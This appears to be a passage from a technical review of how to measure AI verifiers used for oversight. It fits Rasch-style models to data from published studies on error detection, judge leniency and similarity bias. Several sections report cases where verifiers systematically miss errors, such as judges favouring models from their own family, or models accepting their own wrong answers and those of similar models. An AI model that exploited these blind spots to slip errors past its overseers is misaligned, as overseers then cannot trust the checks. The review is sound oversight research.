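This is a Rasch model in which an item's difficulty is an average for its author plus a deviation for the question. The author's strength covers two skills, setting hard questions and finding errors in other models' answers. Marro and colleagues considered giving these skills separate parameters but decided their data could not support it. If an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the author may have missed an error, and these explanations require opposite changes to the parameters.

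The problem is easy to see in numbers. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and d the chance that the critic exposes a wrong one, and suppose that no criticism of a right answer ever succeeds. Then

P(answer survives) = 1 − (1 − p)d

A survival rate of 80% fits p = 0.8 and d = 1, p = 0.6 and d = 0.5, or p = 0.2 and d = 0.25, so the critic may catch every error or miss three in four. More answers would only make the estimate of the survival rate more precise. More questions wouldn't help either, because a question's author always critiques the answers to it.

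Having several critics examine the same answers would help us compare their ability to find errors. If only 60% of the answers survive a second critic, then (1 − p)d is 0.2 for the first critic and 0.4 for the second, so the second exposes twice as many errors, whatever p is. We still couldn't determine what share of the errors each critic exposes, since the shares might be 50% and 100%, or 25% and 50%. Marro and colleagues give a similar example in which GPT-5.2 upholds an objection to an answer that GPT-3.5 accepted, which shows a difference in critical skill regardless of how hard the question was. Their fitted model has no parameter for critical skill.

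An outside judgment of correctness would determine the level. Using GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, the researchers found that the eight models' answers were correct 16–99% of the time, while their critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 88–96% of the time. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the agreement rate reflects both skill and leniency, and it would overstate the critics' skill if GPT-5.4 missed the same errors they did.

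Contradictions provide some evidence even without a stand-in, because at least one of two incompatible surviving answers to the same question must be wrong. Of the 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2%) were incompatible. The figure was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues suggest that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. But leading models that make the same mistakes would also produce a low figure, since two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

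Across the eight models, strength as an author had a rank correlation of 0.69 with strength as an answerer. Llama 4 Maverick ranked notably higher as an answerer and GPT-4o as an author, so the two strengths are not interchangeable. But author strength combines question-setting and error-finding in one number, so the correlation can't show how closely error-finding is tied to answering. The statistical model's accuracy doesn't help separate the two skills, because any other split between them would have predicted the outcomes equally well. It predicted 92% of held-out outcomes correctly, compared with 65% for a baseline that used only the overall success rate.

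### Who supplies the right answers to hard items

Estimating r requires right answers to judge, and estimating e requires wrong ones. Both can be scarce. If three generators each give 100 answers to an easy item and 100 to a hard one, the Rasch model predicts these counts:

| Generator | Right, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Right, b = 5 | Wrong, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 99 |
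| θ = 2 | 88 | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| θ = 4 | 98 | 2 | 27 | 73 |

The strongest generator gives 27 of the 33 right answers to the hard item but only 2 of the 64 wrong answers to the easy item.

Real data can be just as lopsided. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 66 language models on 1,055 competitive programming problems. On the hard problems, models released before September 2024 succeeded in 3.8% of attempts and later ones in 27.6%. With equal numbers of attempts, the later models would supply 88% of the right answers. Because the earlier models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, giving them ten attempts solved 7.0% of the hard problems on average, compared with the 19.6% that independent attempts would have solved.

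This selection can distort the verdict parameters in several ways. For example, the joint model doesn't allow for stronger generators explaining their right answers more clearly. If they do, right answers to hard items will seem easier to recognise than they are, because nearly all of them come from strong generators. In the example above, if each unit of θ added 0.25 to the logit of the TPR, this omission would make right answers to the hard item look about 0.3 logits easier to recognise, relative to those for the easy item. Researchers can test for the effect by comparing right answers from different generators to the same item.

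Multiple-choice items have the opposite problem. Suppose a generator can solve 5% of a set of hard items and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get 29% of the items right, and 83% of those answers will be lucky guesses. A verifier that reads the reasoning and rejects the lucky guesses will be recorded as failing to recognise right answers, so the estimate of r will be too high.

The most serious distortion concerns wrong answers. Suppose researchers test every generator on items it solves half the time, so that b = θ. In the linked model, the detection equation becomes

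logit TNR = −λ_v + φ_v − ε0 − (ε1 + γ)θ_g

The data can determine only the sum ε1 + γ. If it is 0.5, errors may be harder to detect because the items are harder (ε1 = 0.5, γ = 0) or because the generators are stronger (ε1 = 0, γ = 0.5). If a strong generator does easy work (θ = 4, b = 0), with φ = 1.5 and the other constants at zero, a verifier would catch 82% of its errors under the first explanation and 38% under the second.

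Adaptive tests create almost exactly this design because they favour items that each generator has close to an even chance of solving. They are therefore bad for separating γ from ε1. Even without adaptive testing, strong generators make most of their errors on hard items, so researchers have to look for the rare errors that these generators make on easy ones.

### Estimating verifiers from their agreement

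When nobody knows which answers are right, verifiers can be judged by how often they agree. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Weaver. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B produced 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers scored every answer. The verifiers were language models prompted as judges and reward models, which are trained to score answers. Weaver turns the scores into verdicts, estimates each verifier's TPR and TNR, and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is right.

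The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one verifier's verdict gives no further information about another's. Let π be the share of answers that are right, and let D be a verifier's TPR minus its FPR. For verifiers 1 and 2, the assumption implies

P(both accept) − P(1 accepts) × P(2 accepts) = π(1 − π)D₁D₂

The left-hand side, the covariance C₁₂ of the two verdicts, requires no answer key. With three verifiers there are three covariances, which can be combined to isolate one verifier:

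D₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / (C₂₃π(1 − π))

The verifier's TPR is then its overall acceptance rate plus (1 − π)D₁. For example, if three verifiers each have a TPR and TNR of 0.8 and half the answers are right, every covariance is 0.09. The formula gives D₁ = 0.6, and since the acceptance rate is 0.5, the TPR is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Weaver uses the same information but fits all the pairs of verifiers at once.

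The formula doesn't determine the sign of D₁, because reversing the signs of all the Ds would produce the same covariances. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore have to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance, much as the judge-aware ranking model requires positive sensitivities.

Shared errors break the method. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 tend to misjudge the same answers, which adds some amount k to their covariance. Their agreement then looks like skill. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors gives k = 0.08, and the covariance rises from 0.09 to 0.17. The estimates of the TPR, which equal those of the TNR here, become:

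| Which verifiers share errors | Verifiers 1 and 2 | Verifier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 1 and 2 | 91% | 72% |
| All three | 91% | 91% |

All three verifiers are actually right 80% of the time. In the second row, the verifier with independent errors has the lowest estimated accuracy. In the last row, the estimated error rate is less than half the true rate, although nothing in the estimates looks wrong. If the three verifiers were exact copies, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100%.

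This can happen even with dissimilar verifiers, because if some items are harder to judge than others, as the joint model assumes, verifiers will tend to err on the same items. Suppose the three verifiers are right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the rest, with independent errors on any given item. Pooling the items gives an estimated accuracy of 84%, while the true average is 80%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting the model separately to questions of similar difficulty, which should reduce this bias. But they grouped the questions by the ratio of right to wrong answers, which an overseer without an answer key would not know.

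The covariances don't determine π either. Weaver estimates it from a labelled 1% of the data, sometimes only five to ten questions. If the estimate comes from easier tasks, the error can be large. Suppose 10% of the answers are right but π is set to 50%. Three independent verifiers, each with a TPR and TNR of 80%, would then appear to accept 44% of right answers and reject 92% of wrong ones. They would look strict, but they accept few answers because few are right.

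Weaver is still good at picking answers. Across four benchmarks, its choice was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect verifier. But as with choosing plans in SPLIT, choosing well doesn't require accurate error rates. On GPQA Diamond, success rose from 52.0% to 72.7% after the researchers dropped verifiers that accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing. They report that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns because of correlated biases on hard examples, and that Weaver struggled on a set of competition problems with very few right answers. An overseer would most want an estimate that needs no answer key on hard problems like these.

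### When a new generation of models arrives

Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. It can occur between older and newer models, as well as between people and AI systems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that it is hard to detect because, if every item could be affected, a gap in ability between the groups and a set of effects on the items can fit the data equally well.

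For example, suppose the newer models' log-odds of success are higher than the older models' by 1 on eight items and by 2 on two others. This could mean that the newer models' ability is higher by 1 and the two items have become easier for them, or that their ability is higher by 2 and the eight items have become harder. The standard remedy is anchor items, which researchers have reason to believe are equally hard for both groups of models. Without known anchors, one can choose the explanation with the smallest total of item effects, which here is the first, with two effects of 1 instead of eight. If all items discriminate equally, this choice is correct whenever more than half of them are unaffected.

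That condition may fail for oversight. If a new training method made nearly all of a generator's errors more persuasive, most items would be affected. The smallest-total rule would then treat the change as a general difference between the groups, and the few unaffected items would look like the exceptions.

*CurveShift* looks for differential item functioning between models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Meng and colleagues first show that progress can easily seem to have moved to harder tasks when there is no differential item functioning. In data from METR, an organisation that measures tasks by how long they take human experts, success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year in the earlier period and 37 in the later one. A Rasch model with a single rising ability predicts almost the same later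 figure, 39 points. Only tasks of over four hours improved much faster than the Rasch model predicts, by 21 points a year instead of 13.

To test whether newer models do better on hard problems than their overall ability implies, the researchers turned to the programming problems. On a hard problem, their model is

logit P(right) = aθ − difficulty + δ (for newer models only)

Here a is the discrimination of hard problems and δ is the extra advantage of the newer models. The newer models also have higher θ, which makes a and δ hard to separate. Suppose their θ is 2 units higher than that of the older models, and their log-odds on hard problems are 2.4 higher. Then 2a + δ = 2.4, which many pairs of values satisfy. If all the models in each group had the same ability, the likelihood would be flat along this line. Differences in ability within each group provide some information about a, but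 Meng and colleagues found that the likelihood was still nearly flat, and that the sign of the estimated δ depended on where the fitting procedure started.

They therefore estimated abilities from the easy and medium problems alone, which serve as anchors, and calculated δ for several fixed values of a. Their results lie very close to the line in the invented example:

| Discrimination a | δ = 2.4 − 2a | δ reported in *CurveShift* |
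|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.22 | −0.04 | 0 |

Their main estimate is 0.40, which assumes that hard problems discriminate as well as the others. It would raise success on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. The sign seems fairly certain, since their best estimate of a is 0.83, but the size is not. Before a small correction for bias, the estimate was 0.45 with both easy and medium problems as anchors, 0.72 with only easy ones and 0.32 with only medium ones. It fell to 0.15 when they left out OpenAI's models.

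Fitting a model without δ to all the data, and then checking whether newer models do better than predicted on hard problems, would have missed almost all of the effect. In simulated data with a true δ of 0.5, this procedure recovered only 0.016, because the fitted abilities, difficulties and discriminations had absorbed the rest.

γ is hard to estimate for the same reason. If new generators are 2 units more able than the old ones and their errors are 1 logit harder to detect, γ may be 0.5, or it may be zero and a change in training may have made the errors subtler. Under the first explanation, detection would decline further with every gain in ability, while under the second it could drop only once.

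Meng and colleagues chose the programming benchmark partly because it involves no agent software. On other benchmarks, newer models nearly always run with newer tools, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Oversight data has the same problem if verifiers check only generators of their own generation. A TNR that stays at 80% could mean that nothing has changed, or that φ and γθ have risen by the same amount. Researchers can show old answers to a new verifier at any time, but they can't have an old verifier judge new answers once the company has withdrawn it.

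### A design that identifies most of the model

The best remedy for several of these problems is a crossed design, in which every verifier judges every generator's answers to the same items, and the researchers know which answers are right. Subtraction then removes most of the unknowns. For two verifiers judging the same answers,

difference in logit TPR = (φ₁ − φ₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂)

difference in logit TNR = (φ₁ − φ₂) − (λ₁ − λ₂)

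The gap in ability between two verifiers is half the sum of their differences in logit TPR and logit TNR on the same item. The gap in leniency is half the result of subtracting the logit TNR difference from the logit TPR difference. For example, if one verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 on an item, and another has 0.8 and 0.6, the first is 0.9 logits higher in ability and the two are almost equally lenient.

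When the same verifier checks two generators' wrong answers to the same item, every term in the comparison cancels except −γ(θ₁ − θ₂). The generators' results give θ₁ − θ₂, which lets researchers determine γ. With three or more generators, they can also check whether detection falls linearly as θ rises. With data for every generator-verifier pairing, they can check whether γ differs between verifiers and whether systems judge their own answers more leniently.

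| Part of the design | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| All verifiers judge the same answers | Comparing verifiers in ability and leniency |
| All generators answer the same items | Separating γ from the effect of item difficulty |
| Known correctness | Measuring the TPR and TNR without assuming independent errors |
| Repeated samples of each answer | Finding strong generators' rare errors on easy items, and weak generators' rare successes on hard ones |
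| Anchor items and systems, kept from study to study | Comparing results over time and testing for differential item functioning |
| Errors marked by experts | Seeing whether a verifier rejected an answer for the right reason |

If 15 systems each give four answers to each of 1,000 items, and every system verifies every answer, the study needs 900,000 verdicts. Sending each answer to only three verifiers would reduce this to 180,000, an average of 800 for each of the 225 generator-verifier pairings. The data would still identify the gaps between verifiers, as long as the assignments overlap enough to connect all the verifiers.

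*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides an example to follow for data with marked errors. Its five datasets cover subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or found to have specific errors, which they identified. The researchers asked language models to judge whether each solution was correct and to describe any error.

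Models that gave good verdicts did not always describe the errors well. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the error. The best model on that dataset identified the error in 69% of the flawed solutions. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Some of these failures may be differences in wording, since a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched and the experts often disagreed with each other.

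Marked errors help with leniency too. Let f be the chance that a verifier finds the real error in a wrong answer, and h the chance that it rejects the answer anyway when it hasn't found it:

TNR = f + (1 − f)h

A TNR of 0.8 could come from a verifier that finds 80% of errors and otherwise accepts, or from one that finds 60% and rejects half of the rest on suspicion. Marked errors determine f, and therefore h. Unlike λ, h has a natural zero, so it measures how strict a verifier is without reference to other verifiers or items.

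The design still can't put θ and φ on a common scale, so any common scale has to be set by convention. The design also requires someone to know the right answers. For tasks that nobody can yet mark, an analyst has to extrapolate the recognition and detection difficulties from easier items, using the fitted slopes.

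## Is the ability to check answers separate from the ability to produce them?

The simplest version of the joint model uses one ability for both activities, so that a verifier's φ is a linear function of its own θ. Studies that test this idea often conclude that answering and checking are related, which can mean any of three things:

- Models that answer better also check better.
- A given model checks better on the items it can answer.
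- Models are right more often when they check than when they answer.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. The table shows this for two models, with θ = 0 and θ = 2, and two items, with b = −2 and b = 0. The first row follows from the Rasch model. Each of the other rows gives invented rates of correct verdicts for which only one claim is true.

| | Weaker model, easy item | Weaker model, hard item | Stronger model, easy item | Stronger model, hard item |
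|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88% | 50% | 98% | 88% |
| Right verdicts: better solvers check better | 62% | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Right verdicts: solvable items are checked better | 73% | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Right verdicts: checking is easier on average | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The claims also concern different parameters. The first is about the correlation between θ and φ across systems. The second is about an item-by-item link within a single system, where θ and φ are constants and so can't produce it. That link arises if items that are hard to answer are also hard to judge (positive slopes ρ1 and ε1), or if a model has more knowledge relevant to some items than its overall ability implies. The third claim compares the size of a typical φ with the recognition and detection difficulties r and e.

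### Better solvers check other models' answers better

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics, general knowledge and science. To compare solving with checking, they had 21 of the models judge their own and each other's answers. They averaged the results separately for a model's own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as Qwen3) and answers from other families.

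A model's solving accuracy correlated positively with the accuracy of its verdicts, whether it checked its own answers, its family's or other families'. Better solvers also tended to have a higher false positive rate on their own and their family's answers, meaning that they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. For other families' answers, this correlation was slightly negative. Verifier gain, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, was smallest for self-checking and largest across families. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did.

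The positive correlation for self-checking is partly automatic, because a model that accepted all its own answers would be exactly as accurate at checking as at solving. The correlation when models check answers from other model families is better evidence for the first claim, because strong and weak verifiers then judge largely the same answers.

The gains from self-checking may also be small because even a good verifier can add little to a generator that is nearly always right, but this can't explain why the false positive rate rises.

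Lu and colleagues suggest that some models check their work before they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If Qwen3 has already checked an answer, it has missed any remaining mistakes at least once. A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training is consistent with this. The training made them better at solving problems and more useful for checking other model families' answers, but it raised their false positive rate on their own answers.

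None of this yet requires a second ability. If φ = α0 + α1·θ, a model that checks its own answers has

logit TNR = −λ + α0 − e + (α1 − γ)θ

When γ is larger than α1, stronger models catch a smaller share of their own errors. With α0 = 1, α1 = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and the other terms at zero, a model with θ = 0 would catch 73% of its own errors and a model with θ = 2 would catch 65%. The stronger model would still catch more of a third model's errors. If that third model had θ = 0, the stronger model would catch 83% of its errors and the weaker model would catch 73%.

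The results within families are harder to explain with a single ability. If one ability determined both producing and checking answers, the largest model in a family, which checks only smaller relatives, should accept fewer wrong answers than the smallest, which checks only larger ones. But Lu and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose with size in the DeepSeek family. Larger models might be more lenient in general, but the slight fall in false positives across families is evidence against that. Another possibility is that related models tend to miss the same errors.

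### Do models judge best what they can answer?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined the second claim with 11 judge models and 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions, then judged answers from three weaker models. The researchers scored the verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR. Every judge scored much higher on the questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 91% on those questions and 35% on the rest.

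This looks like a very strong link, but questions the judge can answer tend to be ones the other models can answer too. A judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 89% on a set where 80% of the answers were right, and 33% on a set where 20% were right. The real judges also accepted too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share they accepted was 11–22 percentage points higher than the share that was right.

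Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that runs through a third variable. Let S record whether the judge solved the question, J whether its verdict was right, and C whether the answer it judged was correct. The partial correlation is

r(S,J given C) = [r(S,J) − r(S,C)·r(J,C)] / √[(1 − r(S,C)²)(1 − r(J,C)²)]

Suppose a judge can solve half the questions, and the generator solves 80% of those and 20% of the others. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question. Its verdicts will be right 82% of the time on questions it can solve and 58% of the time on the rest, even though being able to solve a question doesn't affect how it judges an answer. The correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is 0.26. The generator's correctness has a correlation of 0.60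 with the judge's solving and 0.44 with the judge's verdict being right. The product of these is also 0.26, so the partial correlation between solving and judging, controlling for the generator's correctness, is zero.

In the real data the partial correlations were low but positive:

| Dataset | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.13 | 0.29 |
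| MT-Bench Writing | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Of the 33 partial correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues infer that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability, which seems too strong. Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes can be low even when the effect is large. For example, if a judge can solve half the questions and 80% of its verdicts are right, a correlation of 0.25 means it judges correctly on 90% of the questions it can solve and 70% of the others. Each partial correlation also concerns a single judge, so it measures the link between item difficulties rather than between θ and φ. When Lin and colleagues compared whole models, those that answered better were generally better judges.

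A study that doesn't control for whether the solutions being checked are correct can greatly overstate the link between solving problems and checking solutions. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy was 34–46 percentage points higher on problems that the same model had solved. However, on the MATH problems, GPT-5 judged 87% of the error-free solutions correctly and only 7% of the flawed ones. That difference alone would produce its whole 46-point gap if 79% of the solutions were error-free among the problems it solved and 21% among the others. The scores are also suspiciously low. In one example, GPT-4 described the error correctly but gave the wrong step number, so a difference in how the steps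 were numbered may account for some of the failures.

Knowing the correct answer can help a model judge responses. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two responses. The models chose wrongly on 14.9–35.2% of the problems they could solve, compared with 50% for random guessing. When given the correct answer, all the models reached roughly 95% accuracy. The researchers attribute the failures to models solving problems less well when asked to judge. They then trained a small model to solve each problem before judging, rewarding it for both steps, and its average judging accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.7%.

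The link between answering and judging depends partly on how the judging is done. When Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly, because a wrong reference misleads the judge.

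Taken to its limit, this procedure turns checking into answering. Suppose a verifier solves an item with probability p and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the chance that, when both it and the generator are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then

TPR = p and FPR = (1 − p)c

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If c rises to 0.75 because the two systems make similar mistakes, it accepts 30% of wrong answers. This kind of verifier has only one ability, but predicting how many errors it will catch also requires knowing how similar the two systems are.

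### Where checking is easier than answering

Lu and colleagues found two clusters of tasks. The first contained competition mathematics, school arithmetic, sudoku and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On these tasks, verdicts were accurate relative to how often models solved the items, and verifier gains were larger. The second contained matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions, and two sets of MMLU questions on science and social science.

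A filled sudoku grid or a set of 3SAT values is quick to check against the rules. But checking an answer to a factual question takes a model much the same knowledge as producing it, and checking a matrix product mostly means multiplying again. The puzzles were small, with 12 empty cells per sudoku and at most eight variables per 3SAT problem, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Across the nine tasks, verdicts were more accurate on those that models solved more often. Again, some of this is automatic when verifiers tend to accept answers. But the two clusters show that how hard an item is to solve doesn't determine how hard it is to check. In the lines that relate r and e to b, at least the intercepts, ρ0 and ε0, need to vary with the kind of task.

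Mathematical proofs are a more demanding test, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

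Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, but the comparison favours checking. If S is the share of right steps in a solution, then

share of right verdicts = S × TPR + (1 − S) × TNR

A model that accepted every step would score exactly S, so scoring higher takes some skill when most steps are right. But when only 20% of the steps are right, a coin toss would beat S by scoring 50%. The marking scheme also makes it easier to beat S because it counts every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. One early mistake can therefore make most of a proof's steps wrong, and a checker that notices it can get many verdicts right at once.

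Pandit and colleagues also tested a wider set of models on all the steps, and reported both the ordinary average of the TPR and TNR and their harmonic mean. Those two figures are enough to recover the rates themselves. Setting the average r and e of these steps to zero and folding the generator effect into e, the rates then give each verifier's φ and λ:

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Ability φ | Leniency λ |
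|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The weakest verifiers accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of verifiers roughly follows how well they solve hard mathematics problems, which supports the first claim. But these five models differ about twice as much in leniency as in ability. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120B have nearly the same φ, yet one misses 56% of the wrong steps and the other 38%, a difference that a single number per verifier would not show.

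### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Factual questions are in Lu and colleagues' less favourable cluster, but models can sometimes recognise a fact that they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, the models learned to tell right statements from wrong ones before they could produce the answers. With enough training, the gap usually closed. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost recall faster than recognition.

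The researchers found a similar pattern in commercial models using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both with the best-known ones. For facts in between, they were better at recognising than recalling. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

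That is a balanced accuracy of 84%, but guessing would give 50%. A model that knew 68% of the verdicts and guessed the rest would also score 84%, so the fairer comparison is 68% with 50%. If two people proposed different scores, one of them right, and GPT-5.4's verdicts on the two were independent, it would accept only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

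Davidson and colleagues next changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a related error with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

These findings are hard to fit into the joint model for two reasons. First, the gap depends on how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so the same fact can be hard to recall but easy to recognise for one model, and easy both to recall and to recognise for another. Second, the joint model gives each item a single e, but one wrong answer to a question can be much harder to detect than another.

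Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models can generate impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with language and images supported this, though results varied by task. Davidson and colleagues cite the paper as a case where models are better at generating than at checking, and suggest that it involves a different kind of task from recalling facts. More recently, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reported that language models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. They were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they tended to miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving the models explicit marking criteria helped.

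So whether the third claim holds depends on the task, how tempting the wrong answers are, and how one accounts for guessing.

### Similar models accept each other's mistakes

Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly for pairs drawn from 12 models, by converting the models' solutions into lists of numbers and comparing them. The more alike the solutions of generator and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. They then tried a second measure, the average log-likelihood per token that the verifier assigned to the generator's text, and subtracted each generator's average so that predictable writing wouldn't count as similarity. The fitted slopes were:

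| Change per unit of log-likelihood | Within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | +0.238 | +0.459 |
| Verifier gain | +0.043 | −0.183 |

Similarity can also be measured by shared mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) calculated how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. They then had nine judge models, which were not given an answer key, mark free-text answers from 39 models. Judges tended to accept more answers from models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged (correlations of 0.35–0.65, depending on the judge). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of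 the questions (51% against 41%).

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fitted an equation close to the one the joint model would need. The equation predicted 7,489 verdicts from an effect for each judge, an effect for each model being judged, and a term for whether the two belonged to the same family. After accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable responses, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

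Evidence that models favour their own writing is more mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference of models for their own text. It also describes two other studies. In one, 20 judges compared equally good answers, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other model's. The other found that most self-preference on checkable tasks was justified because the judge's own answer was right. However, preferring one of two answers is different from failing to spot an error.

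Even a verifier's high false positive rate on its own work can mislead unless it is compared with other verifiers' rates on that work. In the Hard2Verify data, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own proofs. GPT-5 also caught its smallest share in Gemini's proofs, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty and generator strength also affect which errors verifiers catch.

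### One ability, two abilities, or an added term

A single ability would be a reasonable first guess for ranking models as checkers of other families' answers, but it isn't enough to predict which answers a verifier will wrongly accept. A separate leniency parameter is needed to explain the Hard2Verify results, and after a fact is updated, a model can stop giving the old answer but still accept it. Two correlated abilities are a safer default than one, because if their correlation turned out to be nearly perfect, the two-ability model would reduce to the one-ability version and little would be lost. None of these studies estimates that correlation while allowing for measurement error, so its size is still unknown.

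Two abilities per system still can't represent shared blind spots, because these belong to a pair of systems. The simplest remedy is to make a verifier more lenient towards generators that resemble it:

logit TPR = λ_v + φ_v − r_i + κ × similarity

logit TNR = −λ_v + φ_v − e_i − γθ_g − κ × similarity

Here κ is the strength of the effect. Suppose a generator is right half the time, φ is 1.5 and the other terms are zero. The TPR, TNR and precision are then all 82%. If κ × similarity is 1, the TPR rises to 92%, the TNR falls to 62% and precision falls to 71%. The log diagnostic odds ratio is 3 in both cases, so it would not reveal the loss of precision. Similarity may affect right and wrong answers by different amounts, in which case each equation needs its own κ.

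The crossed design, in which every verifier judges every generator's answers to the same items, can supply the data to estimate κ. However, Goel and colleagues report that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so similarity and θ tend to rise together. Researchers who studied only strong, similar models could mistake κ for γ and wrongly conclude that the models' errors are just as hard for a dissimilar verifier to catch.

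## How do task difficulty and generator strength change what verifiers catch?

In the joint model, the slope ρ1 measures how much harder right answers become to recognise as an item gets harder to solve, and the slope ε1 measures how much harder wrong answers become to detect. The generator effect γ measures how much harder wrong answers become to detect when an abler system writes them. The most direct evidence on these effects comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 language models answer problems and judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. They answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 academic questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 problems on reasoning in ordinary language, drawn from 12 benchmarks in total.

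Every model answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty is its average pass rate over all the models, so 0.9 means easy and 0.1 means hard. Each verifier judged eight answers per problem from every generator, four right and four wrong where possible. This split includes some of the rare right answers to hard problems and rare wrong answers to easy ones, which are needed to estimate r and e.

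### Hard problems and rejected right answers

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three subjects and across model families, but the TNR showed no clear trend. In the joint model, this means ρ1 is above zero and ε1 is near zero.

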